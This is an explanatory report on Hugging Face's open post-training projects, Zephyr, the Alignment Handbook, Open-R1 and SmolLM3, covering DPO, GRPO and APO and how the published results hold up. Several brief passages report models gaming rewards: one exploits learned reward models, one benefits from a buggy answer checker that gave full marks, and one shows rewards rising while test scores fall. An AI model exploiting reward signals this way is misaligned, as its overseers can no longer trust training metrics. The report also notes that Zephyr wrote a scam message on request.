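# Hugging Face's open post-training projects and its leaders' claims that open AI can catch up

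## Post-training and Hugging Face's first open recipe: Zephyr and the Alignment Handbook

Hugging Face is an American company, based in New York and Paris, that runs the website where most developers of openly shared AI models publish them. Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded it in 2016 to make a chatbot app for teenagers, and later turned it into a platform for sharing models and data. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), announced that the chipmaker would buy the company for $12.93 billion. He said the platform had more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and promised that it would stay open to every model builder and every make of chip. The sale is still pending. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relays a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is asking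 whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. In early December, Nvidia still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

Hugging Face also employs researchers who train their own models and publish their methods. Much of this work concerns post-training, the later stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. A base model has learned from a huge collection of documents only to predict the next piece of text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, since questions on the web often come in lists.

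"Open" can mean two things. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers it learned in training) and run or modify it, but its developer may keep the data and training code secret. A fully open model also comes with the data, code and settings, so that others can repeat the training. The nonprofit laboratory Ai2 (2026), for instance, releases training data, intermediate checkpoints, data mixes and evaluations along with its weights. Weights alone let outsiders use a model but don't show them how to make the next one, so the difference matters for whether open developers can match closed laboratories such as OpenAI, which sell access to their best models and publish neither weights nor recipes.

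Zephyr-7B, which Hugging Face released in October 2023, combined the two: a published post-training recipe on top of a base model with secret origins.

### From Mistral-7B to a chat model

Zephyr was built on Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) picked it as the strongest base model of its size at the time. Mistral has disclosed nothing about the model's training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Zephyr* entry. In Zephyr's model card, the description that accompanies the download, Hugging Face could only guess that the data included a mix of web pages, books and code.

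The first training stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which trainers show the model example prompts and answers and adjust its parameters to make those answers more probable. People can write the answers, at some expense, but the Zephyr team took them from a stronger model. This practice is called distillation, and the stronger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. The answers came from UltraChat, a public dataset of 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo had generated across 30 topics.

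The team first trained a model on all of UltraChat, but it capitalized words incorrectly and would begin with "I don't have personal experiences" when someone asked how to clean a car. The team then fixed the capitalization errors, which affected about 5% of the data, and filtered out unhelpful replies. This left about 200,000 dialogues, roughly one in seven of the originals. The team trained the final model on these for one epoch, or a single pass through the data.

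SFT gives a model answers to copy but no signal about which of two plausible answers is better. For that signal, the Zephyr team used UltraFeedback, another public dataset, which has 64,000 prompts and four answers to each from a pool of models that included Claude, Falcon and Llama. GPT-4 had rated every answer on criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed the instruction. To make each preference pair, the team marked the answer with the highest average rating as "chosen" and a random one of the other three as "rejected". Tunstall and colleagues chose at random instead of always rejecting the worst answer because they wanted more variety and a harder task.

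Zephyr's entire post-training signal came from other models, mostly OpenAI's. Nobody wrote or rated anything by hand for it.

### How direct preference optimization works

The established way to use preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then generates new answers, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts it to favour those with high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues had published in May 2023, trains the language model directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers.

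The trick is algebraic. Suppose the aim is to earn as much reward as possible without drifting too far from the SFT model, written π₀, and let β set the penalty for drifting. The best possible model π for that aim has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives

reward(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is an answer and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. In other words, a language model's own probabilities already imply a reward for each answer: how much more probable the answer has become since SFT, on a log scale, times β. When two answers share a prompt, the Z terms cancel.

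The standard model of preferences then says that the chosen answer c beats the rejected answer r with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair is the negative log of that probability:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(c|x) / π₀(c|x) ) − β log( π(r|x) / π₀(r|x) ) )

The Zephyr team used β = 0.1. At the start, the model in training is identical to the SFT model, so both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training then raises the log-ratio of the chosen answer to +2, making it about 7.4 times as probable as before, and lowers that of the rejected answer to −1, making it about 0.37 times as probable. The margin is now 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is 0.574, the loss falls to 0.554. Further updates on this pair will be slightly smaller, because their size is proportional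 to 1 − σ(margin), which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.426.

At each step, a frozen copy of the SFT model and the model in training both compute the probability of the two answers, and the trainer then calculates the loss and adjusts the parameters. The training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 chips. That is very little compute, though the figure leaves out Mistral's pre-training and the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 output used to build the two datasets.

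### The scores and the ablation

The team reported results on two chat benchmarks. MT-Bench has 160 questions in eight areas, with a follow-up to each opening question, and GPT-4 grades the replies from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 questions without follow-ups, and it measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (win %) |
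|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 billion | 7.34 | 90.60 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7 billion | 6.84 | – |
| Llama2-Chat | 70 billion | 6.86 | 92.66 |
| WizardLM | 70 billion | 7.71 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | undisclosed | 7.94 | 89.37 |
| Claude 2 | undisclosed | 8.06 | 91.36 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.99 | 95.28 |

The main result was the comparison with Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times the size that Meta had tuned with a large amount of human feedback. Zephyr beat it on MT-Bench and scored about two points lower on AlpacaEval, a gap of roughly twice the standard error. Zephyr scored below GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench and slightly above it on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 scored well above Zephyr on both.

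Zephyr's score is partly due to its base model. Mistral's chat version, Mistral-Instruct, also has 7 billion parameters and scored 6.84, level with Llama2-Chat-70B. The Hugging Face recipe added half a point over Mistral's own post-training.

Zephyr also had large weaknesses that its chat scores did not show. Tunstall and colleagues say it was much worse than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding, and Hugging Face lists a score of 12.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One sample in the paper, which the team admits it cherry-picked in Zephyr's favor, concerns a startup that spends $8,000 on software in one year and half as much in the next. The SFT model put the total at $16,000. After DPO, the model correctly answered $12,000. Asked a follow-up about a third year, it correctly worked out that year's spending as $2,000, but then added $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000 to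 get $12,000 instead of $14,000.

The team ran an ablation, repeating the training with parts left out, to find out which stage was responsible for the results. Each variant below was trained for one epoch per stage.

| Training on top of Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (win %) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
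| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |

The recipe fails without SFT. A model trained only with DPO could answer a riddle about overtaking in a race, but it had not learned the chat format, so it kept going after the answer and repeatedly printed the markers that open a new turn.

The evidence for DPO is less clear. It added 0.36 points on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval it added 0.42 points, which is not a detectable gain because each score has a standard error of about 1.2. Tunstall and colleagues describe "a large increase in both benchmarks", which is too strong for this comparison. The third row supports their case better. There the model was trained to copy the best UltraFeedback answers, and it got worse. Any benefit from DPO therefore seems to have come from the contrast between answers, not simply from exposure to good ones.

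The rest of Zephyr's lead came from running DPO for three epochs instead of one, which raised its MT-Bench score from 7.00 to 7.34 and its AlpacaEval score from 86.07 to 90.60. The team compared different numbers of epochs using the same MT-Bench scores it then reported, so a little of this gain may come from picking a lucky run.

The longer run is also odd because the model overfit, which normally hurts performance. After the first epoch it had begun to memorize its training pairs, and it soon ranked nearly all of them correctly. The training log in Hugging Face's model card also tracks preference pairs that the model did not train on. On those pairs, the loss fell to about 0.50 early in the first epoch, then climbed to 0.75 by the end of the run, which is worse than the 0.693 of a model that has learned nothing. The final model still ranked 78% of the unseen pairs correctly, but it had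 become very confident, and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. For example, a pair with a margin of −3 has a loss of 3.05.

The log also differs from the worked example above, where the chosen answer became more probable. In the real run, both answers became far less probable, with the average log-ratio ending at about −45 for chosen answers and −83 for rejected ones. DPO rewards only the gap between the two, which widened because the probability of the rejected answers fell faster. It is not obvious why a model in this state should chat better, and the team itself called the result surprising.

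### What the team conceded

The team said the main limitation was using GPT-4 to grade both benchmarks. GPT-4 is known to favor models distilled from it, as well as long answers that may be wrong, and Zephyr had been trained on its ratings. A high score therefore shows that training moved Zephyr towards answers that GPT-4 rates highly, which is an achievement for a few hours of computing, but it is weaker evidence that people found the answers useful. Zephyr nearly tied with GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval yet failed seven in eight grade-school math problems, which suggests that a model can score well without being nearly as useful.

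The team also had not tried the method on larger models, where it thought the gains might be greater. Two of the 70-billion-parameter open models in its comparison beat Zephyr.

"Alignment" in the paper's subtitle, *Direct Distillation of LM Alignment*, means that the model does what the user intends. Tunstall and colleagues say they did not consider whether it produced harmful outputs or illegal advice. When they asked for a scam text message, both the SFT and DPO models wrote one, though the DPO model added a disclaimer about educational purposes. They thought that adding hostile prompts to the DPO data would probably improve safety.

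Hugging Face writes more bluntly about safety in the model card than in the paper. It says the team removed the datasets' "in-built alignment" because this raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, and that Zephyr is consequently "likely to generate problematic text when prompted to do so". The gap in safety was therefore partly a choice. MT-Bench did not discourage it because its judge scores helpfulness on mostly harmless questions, and so rarely penalizes a model for complying with harmful requests.

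These scores are now outdated because MT-Bench and AlpacaEval have long been too easy for newer chat models. Developers now rely more on problems with checkable answers, such as the AIME 2025 competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond science questions that Weights & Biases cites for a later Hugging Face model.

### The Alignment Handbook

The code was probably the more durable product. On November 10, 2023, Hugging Face released the Alignment Handbook, a public repository with everything needed to repeat Zephyr's post-training. The company's stated reason was that few public resources explained how to train on preferences, what data to collect or what to measure. The first version, which survives on PyPI's *The Alignment Handbook* page, consisted mainly of training and evaluation scripts and "recipes". Each recipe was a settings file that held every parameter of one training run, including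 the learning rate. Users with a rack of A100 GPUs could retrain the full model, and those with less hardware could use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged.

Along with the code, the team released No Robots, a dataset of 10,000 instructions and answers that skilled human annotators had written from scratch. It offered a way to do SFT without copying a closed model, but it was about a twentieth the size of the filtered UltraChat. The team also released reference models for Zephyr's SFT and DPO stages, in full and low-memory versions, which are listed on Hugging Face's *H4 Alignment Handbook* page. Anyone who repeats the recipe can check each stage against them.

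The Handbook grew for almost two years. The project's own news list, which Ecosyste.ms' *alignment-handbook* page reproduces, gives these additions:

- January 2024: a comparison of DPO with two rival preference methods, KTO and IPO.
- February 2024: a recipe for Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles.
- March 2024: a Zephyr built on Google's Gemma 7B, and StarChat2, a 15-billion-parameter coding assistant.
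- April 2024: a Zephyr with 141 billion parameters, made with the company Argilla and the Korean institute KAIST. It used ORPO, which merges SFT and preference training into one stage.
- August 2024 to July 2025: recipes for the company's small SmolLM models, ending with SmolLM3.

The February recipe added some of the safety work missing from Zephyr. The April model was far larger than the original, but it used ORPO and a different base model, so it doesn't show whether Zephyr's method would have scaled.

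In the first version of the Alignment Handbook, Hugging Face promised to cover reward modeling and rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers and trains on the best. The later version repeated the promise, but its scripts covered only continued pre-training, SFT, DPO and ORPO, and its layout no longer included a folder for teaching chapters. The project also relied heavily on Lewis Tunstall, the paper's first author. Ecosyste.ms credits him with 50 of the 103 recorded changes to the code, which came from 29 contributors. More than 5,000 GitHub users had starred the project, and about 450 had made their own copies to modify.

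Outsiders could therefore repeat only the last few hours of a much longer process. Mistral kept its training of the base model secret, and the teacher models belonged to OpenAI. The methods would also soon be outdated, as none of the Handbook's four training scripts did reinforcement learning. Zephyr co-author Nathan Lambert and his colleague Finbarr Timbers place the next big change in 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning the center of post-training (Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*).

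## Open-R1: the attempt to rebuild DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that was competitive with OpenAI's o1, according to Neowin's *Hugging Face wants to make DeepSeek R1 fully open*. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes the training.

DeepSeek started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. It first made R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples to copy. The model attempted mathematics, coding and logic problems, a program checked the answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

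R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, though, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages: SFT on a few thousand readable examples, reinforcement learning, more SFT on a broader mix of data, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. It then distilled R1 into six smaller Qwen and Llama models by training them on R1's reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer.

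Anyone could download these models, but DeepSeek did not release the training data or code. TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025) quotes Elie Bakouch, a researcher at Hugging Face, as saying that control over the data and the process is critical for using a model responsibly in sensitive areas.

Within about a week, Hugging Face had started Open-R1 to rebuild the missing pieces. The launch post, Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, has a plan in three steps:

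1. Distil a high-quality reasoning dataset from R1 and use it to replicate DeepSeek's small distilled models.
2. Replicate the pure reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which would require large new datasets.
3. Go from a base model to a reasoning model in several stages, as DeepSeek had done for R1.

The team hoped to replicate R1 in a few weeks, TechCrunch reported, partly with Hugging Face's own cluster of 768 Nvidia H100 chips.

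### The mathematics data

The team began step 1 with mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The researchers took 400,000 problems from NuminaMath 1.5, a public collection with reference answers, and had R1 write two solutions to most of them and four to some. This produced about 800,000 traces.

Hugging Face found that R1's answers in another public dataset averaged 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and some ran past 20,000. The team set a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer and spread the work over 512 H100 chips. At first it got 15 solutions per chip-hour, or about 180,000 a day. R1 does not fit on one chip, so the team calculated this rate by dividing the output of a 32-chip group by 32. With faster software for running the model, the team got 25 per chip-hour, or about 300,000 a day, and it had all its solutions within days.

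Hugging Face then used its Math-Verify program to compare each final answer with the reference answer. Its February update, *Open R1* (2025), reports that 55% of the problems had at least one correct solution. Math-Verify also rejected some correct solutions because it could not parse their answers, so the team had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct compare the answers for some of the rejected problems. This recovered 28,000 problems. The published dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, has about 220,000 problems.

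These numbers don't quite add up. As one reader pointed out, 55% of 400,000 is already 220,000, so the Llama check should have brought the total to 248,000. A team member replied that they had run the Llama check on only one of the dataset's two parts, but that doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The checking may also have mattered less than the effort suggests. In March the team trained models on differently filtered versions of the same 200,000 samples. Early in training, the model trained on the most strictly filtered data scored 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 61% for the model trained on unfiltered data. The gap then shrank, and the unfiltered model remained competitive even though some of its examples were wrong. The OpenThoughts project, a collaboration among Stanford and other institutions, later tried many ways of filtering answers, and none helped significantly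 (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025, *OpenThoughts*). Filtering may help little because a trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain a lot of sound reasoning.

### How close the copies came

In February 2025 Hugging Face announced that it had matched DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. It had trained a Qwen mathematics model of the same size on the 94,000 problems that gave the best results. It left out a larger part of the dataset, which included easier school questions. The new model scored 90.6% on MATH-500, against 91.6% for DeepSeek's. On AIME 2024 it solved 11 problems (36.7%) against 13 (43.3%). Both models scored 40% on AIME 2025, when only the first 15 problems had been released.

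"Match" was a generous description of the AIME 2024 result, but a test of 30 problems could hardly settle the question, since luck can easily account for a difference of two problems. DeepSeek had reported 55.5% for the model that Hugging Face measured at 43.3%. Hugging Face later got 50.8% when it averaged 64 attempts at each problem.

Hugging Face made a better comparison in May. It released Mixture-of-Thoughts, a dataset of 350,000 R1 traces in mathematics, coding and science, and used it to train OpenR1-Distill-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same base model DeepSeek had used. The training took five passes through the data on eight chips. Hugging Face also added two benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems sorted by date. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues,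 2026) tested the same two models independently.

| Benchmark (% correct) | OpenR1, tested by Hugging Face | DeepSeek 7B, tested by Hugging Face | OpenR1, tested by Guha and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B, tested by Guha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 57.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8 | 52.4 | 58.9 | 33.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 39.4 | 37.4 | – | – |
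| LiveCodeBench, May 2023 to May 2024 | – | – | 37.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | – | – | 30.7 | 34.5 |

Hugging Face declared step 1 complete based on its own results. In those results, its model led by less than half a problem on AIME 2024 and trailed by about 22 problems out of 500 on MATH-500. The MATH-500 gap is harder to attribute to chance, but the two models tied on that benchmark in the independent test.

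Across 12 benchmarks, Guha and colleagues measured an average score of 47.2 for OpenR1-Distill-7B and 42.9 for DeepSeek's model. Much of the lead comes from GPQA Diamond, where their score of 33.2 for DeepSeek's model looks too low, since DeepSeek reported 49.1 and Hugging Face measured more than 50. Using DeepSeek's figure would shrink the lead from 4.3 points to about 3. DeepSeek's model was clearly better on the older LiveCodeBench problems. Overall, the claim to have replicated the 7B model holds up reasonably well, though the two models don't match on every skill.

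Other open developers soon did better than both. Guha and colleagues' own OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3 after training on 1.2 million public examples. Its teacher was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which was a better teacher than R1 despite scoring lower on the target benchmarks. By June 2025, a public dataset had therefore produced a better model of this size than DeepSeek's secret one had. But every model in this comparison that was trained on reasoning traces depended on a stronger model to generate them.

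### Competitive programming

Programs can be checked by running them against test cases, but *Open R1* (2025), Hugging Face's March update, reports that the public tests for problems from the contest website CodeForces miss some errors. The website shows only about the first 500 characters of each test case, so public datasets built from it contain only the short, easy tests. The team took seven problems for which R1's solution had passed every public test and submitted the solutions to the website. All seven failed the full tests. Reinforcement learning on the public tests would therefore have rewarded some wrong programs.

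For a reliable test, the team used problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students that publishes its full test sets. The team ran more than 40 models on them, with the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. Two of the models were its own, OlympicCoder-7B and OlympicCoder-32B, which it had made by training Qwen coding models on R1's C++ solutions to CodeForces problems.

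OlympicCoder-32B scored higher than R1, the model that generated its training solutions. It was trained with ten passes through contest solutions, starting from a model already built for coding, whereas R1 is a general-purpose model. The team's method of choosing submissions favored longer answers, which may also have affected the ranking. Hugging Face acknowledged that this could penalize models that don't reason at length. No model scored high enough for a medal, which would have required beating half of the human contestants, though o1 came close to bronze.

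Some of the most reusable results were about training. To save computing, developers often use sample packing, which joins several examples into chunks of equal length. Reasoning traces are so long that the chunk boundaries can separate a question from its answer. A model trained with packing could barely solve any LiveCodeBench problems, while one trained without it improved for several epochs. Hugging Face suspected that the gap was unusually large because it had trained on C++ and tested on Python, but packing gave worse results on every dataset the team tried. Doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, added almost 10 points on LiveCodeBench.

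The models also reasoned only about questions similar to their training data. They wrote a long reasoning trace for a contest problem but answered "What is 1+1?" in the style of the original Qwen chat model. The team fixed this by starting every reply with the marker that opens a reasoning block.

### How group relative policy optimization works

For step 2, Hugging Face needed to produce reasoning without a teacher, using the algorithm behind R1-Zero, group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

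DPO, the method used for Zephyr, learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. With GRPO, the model writes a group of new answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The trainer then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

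Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The trainer adjusts the parameters to make the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65.

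If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The model then learns nothing about how to solve the problem, despite the computing time used to generate eight long answers. GRPO can therefore only help a model learn from problems it already solves some of the time, so developers have to find problems of suitable difficulty. Open-R1's code includes a tool that measures how often a model solves each problem, so that users can filter out those that are too easy or too hard.

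To keep training from changing the model too much, GRPO limits, or clips, how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability. Like DPO, it also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. PPO, the older algorithm, needs a second network to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computing.

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers, Guo and colleagues, had seen models exploit them during long training runs.

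Hugging Face added GRPO to TRL, its open library for post-training, about a week after starting Open-R1. Users supply a model, a set of prompts and one or more reward functions. By March they could also give the rewards different weights and reuse each batch of answers for several updates. According to Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, GRPO has since become the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for open reasoning models.

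### What happened to steps 2 and 3

In March 2025 Hugging Face said it had the main pieces to complete steps 1 and 2. Lewis Tunstall, who had led the Zephyr paper, then publicly logged the step 2 experiments under his username in lewtun (2025), *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*.

Tunstall wanted to match or beat DeepSeek's result from pure reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was much smaller than R1-Zero. DeepSeek had found this method less effective than distillation at that size, but *DAPO*, a paper from another group, had since reported that a modified GRPO could beat the distilled model in mathematics. Tunstall started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

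He soon found a serious bug in the reward. The answer checker could not read plain reference answers such as "6", and when it failed to read one, it gave full marks to any answer the model wrote. Training was still unstable after the fix. Partway through some runs, the answers grew longer and longer, and some degenerated into strings of unrelated words. Removing the drift penalty helped, as did ignoring answers that hit the length limit.

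By April 11 a worse problem had appeared. Rewards kept rising during training, but scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 rose and then fell. Tunstall suspected that the training problems were too easy or too unlike the tests. Removing the easier ones reduced the decline, and when training used the *DAPO* team's set of competition problems, rewards and test scores improved together. The log ends there, with no final model.

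These experiments were also small. Tunstall typically used about 20,000 problems per run. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model nearly 100 times the size, for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or more than 5 million answers in total.

Some signs of work on step 2 appeared later. On April 29, 2025, a user called qgallouedec published R1-Zero-Qwen-7B-Math, which he had trained with GRPO in TRL on a version of the *DAPO* problems, according to the model card and Featherless' *R1-Zero-Qwen-7B-Math* (2025). The model is on a personal account and has less than a quarter of the parameters of Tunstall's target. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math* (2025) also shows a collection named "Open R1-Zero Math" on the project's own page. But the news list in the Open R1 repository ends on May 26, 2025, with only step 1 completed. It announces no model that matches R1-Zero and no results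 for step 3.

Hugging Face never reproduced R1, although its repository is still described as "A fully open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1", with a note that it is a work in progress. When a reader raised this at the launch, an author of the launch post replied that the post was an introduction, "not a claim that we've reproduced R1 yet". Hugging Face finished only the part that relied on DeepSeek's model. The *OpenR1-Distill-7B* model card calls that model "fully open and reproducible", but only its post-training is open, because Alibaba has not released the data used to train the Qwen base model.

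The success of reinforcement learning may depend heavily on the base model. DeepSeek says V3-Base saw many reasoning traces in pre-training, and that some of the web pages it learned from contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2025, Hugging Face noted that people applying GRPO to Llama 3 had not yet seen gains like those with Qwen. Someone using DeepSeek's reinforcement learning code with a different base model might therefore get a much weaker reasoning model.

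Open-R1 was more successful at supplying data to other projects. Guha and colleagues used 600,000 verified samples from OpenR1-Math for an earlier dataset. The model they trained on that dataset, OpenThinker2-32B, was the first to match DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model using public reasoning data. *Open Reasoner Zero* (2025), an open project on pure reinforcement learning, took most of its 129,000 training problems from OpenR1-Math. Hugging Face also used R1 traces in SmolLM3, a small model it trained from scratch.

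## The SmolLM models and their published recipes

Zephyr and Open-R1 both built on base models with secret training data. For its SmolLM series, Hugging Face trained the base models too, so it could publish the whole process.

The first SmolLM models came out in July 2024, with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Hugging Face also released their pre-training data, which consisted of educational web pages, Python code, and synthetic textbooks and stories. SmolLM2 followed in November 2024 in the same three sizes. According to The Decoder, the team tested it after each phase of training, looked for gaps and adjusted the data. This work produced three more public datasets: FineMath for mathematics, Stack-Edu for code and SmolTalk for conversation. Hugging Face also released SmolLM2's training, evaluation and post-training code. SmolLM3, a single model with 3 billion parameters,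 came out in July 2025 and added support for reasoning, longer documents and five European languages besides English.

SmolLM3 is still the newest language model on Hugging Face's page for the team. In April 2026 some of the same researchers published a recipe for synthetic pre-training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) compares prompts, generator models and source texts for making such data. The researchers also released their code and FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens they generated with SmolLM2-1.7B.

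### Pre-training and what it cost

Hugging Face trained the model on 11.2 trillion tokens, using 384 H100 chips for 24 days, or about 221,000 chip-hours, according to its launch post, *SmolLM3* (2025). The data was 85% web text, 12% code and 3% mathematics at first, and 63% web text, 24% code and 13% mathematics by the end. The last stage also included some instruction and reasoning examples, so even the base model was trained on some worked answers.

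The full cost was about twice as high. In October 2025 the team published a book-length account of the project, Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which has a fuller count:

| Work | H100 chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Main run, including downtime | 276,480 |
| Pre-training experiments | 69,120 |
| Mid-training experiments | 46,080 |
| Failed start and debugging | 46,080 |
| Total | 437,760 |

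Hugging Face reports its computing use in chip-hours rather than dollars. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 24-day run would cost about $440,000 and the full total would be about $880,000. Neither figure covers salaries, the final post-training runs or the earlier work of building the datasets. A well-funded university group or a mid-sized company could therefore afford to train a fully open small model, but it would cost far more than Zephyr's few hours on 16 chips.

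The failed start came from a bug that had not appeared in the small experiments. After 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 scored worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point, despite having almost twice as many parameters. Hugging Face had split the model across pairs of chips and accidentally given both chips the same random seed, so the two halves started with related weights instead of independent ones. The training loss looked normal. The team noticed the problem only because it had kept SmolLM2's checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and could compare the two models. It found the bug within a day but had to restart the training run.

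Other problems appeared only at full scale. The 24-terabyte dataset overfilled the shared storage, and the program that fed data to the chips got slower as the planned number of steps grew. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note*, an outside reader's summary, reports that two newer optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the weights) beat the standard one in small tests but tended to become unstable at 3 billion parameters.

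### Mid-training on reasoning traces

Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and post-training that adds a general ability. SmolLM3 had two rounds. The first used 100 billion tokens to increase the length of text the model could handle from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. A mathematical adjustment when the model is used extends this to 128,000.

The second round taught the model general reasoning, so that later stages could concentrate on particular tasks. Hugging Face used 35 billion tokens of reasoning traces from two public datasets, OpenThoughts3 and an Nvidia collection with traces from DeepSeek's R1, and trained on them for four epochs, or about 140 billion tokens. The Playbook says five epochs, but the model card also gives 140 billion tokens.

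Hugging Face fine-tuned the model on the same small SFT dataset with and without this round. With it, scores in thinking mode nearly tripled on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench and rose by 10 points on GPQA Diamond. Scores without thinking rose by 4 to 6 points on the reasoning benchmarks. Much of SmolLM3's reasoning ability therefore came from distillation, as it had in OpenR1-Distill-7B.

### Supervised fine-tuning in two modes

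SmolLM3 can either reason at length or answer directly. Users choose by putting "/think" or "/no_think" in the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation. In direct mode, the software starts the reply with an empty reasoning block, so the model goes straight to the answer.

The SFT data had 1.8 billion tokens, with 1 billion in direct answers and 0.8 billion in answers that included reasoning. Hugging Face found few public reasoning traces for everyday conversation, multi-turn exchanges or languages other than English, so it had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answer existing prompts in reasoning mode. It then trained the model for four epochs.

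When the team asked an early version to talk like a pirate, it ignored the request because a processing bug had deleted the system message from every training example. The team discovered the problem only by chatting with the model, and Hugging Face found that fixing it made no difference to the benchmark scores. Another early version could not switch reasoning on after the first turn of a conversation. The team fixed that with a new dataset of longer exchanges, again generated with Qwen3-32B.

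The team also used sample packing again, though it had badly damaged the Open-R1 coding models. This time the team chose a method that fits examples together by length, which cuts fewer of them in two. Packing made training three to five times faster but still lowered some scores on a small dataset.

### Anchored Preference Optimization

The next stage used preference pairs. For direct answers, the team took pairs from Ai2's public Tülu 3 dataset. No public pairs had reasoning traces, so the team made its own, always labeling the answer from Qwen3-32B "chosen" and the one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about a fiftieth of the parameters, "rejected". Nobody graded the answers, so the method relies on the assumption that the bigger model's answer is better.

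Hugging Face trained on the pairs with Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a variant of DPO. Both methods use the same implied reward, β times an answer's log-ratio. It starts at 0, rises as the answer becomes more probable and falls as the answer becomes less probable. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen answer's reward, R_c, and the rejected answer's, R_r. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that the gap can widen in three ways: the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls, both rise, or both fall. These can produce very different models. The version that Hugging Face used, APO-zero, judges each answer against its own starting point:

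loss = σ(R_r) − σ(R_c)

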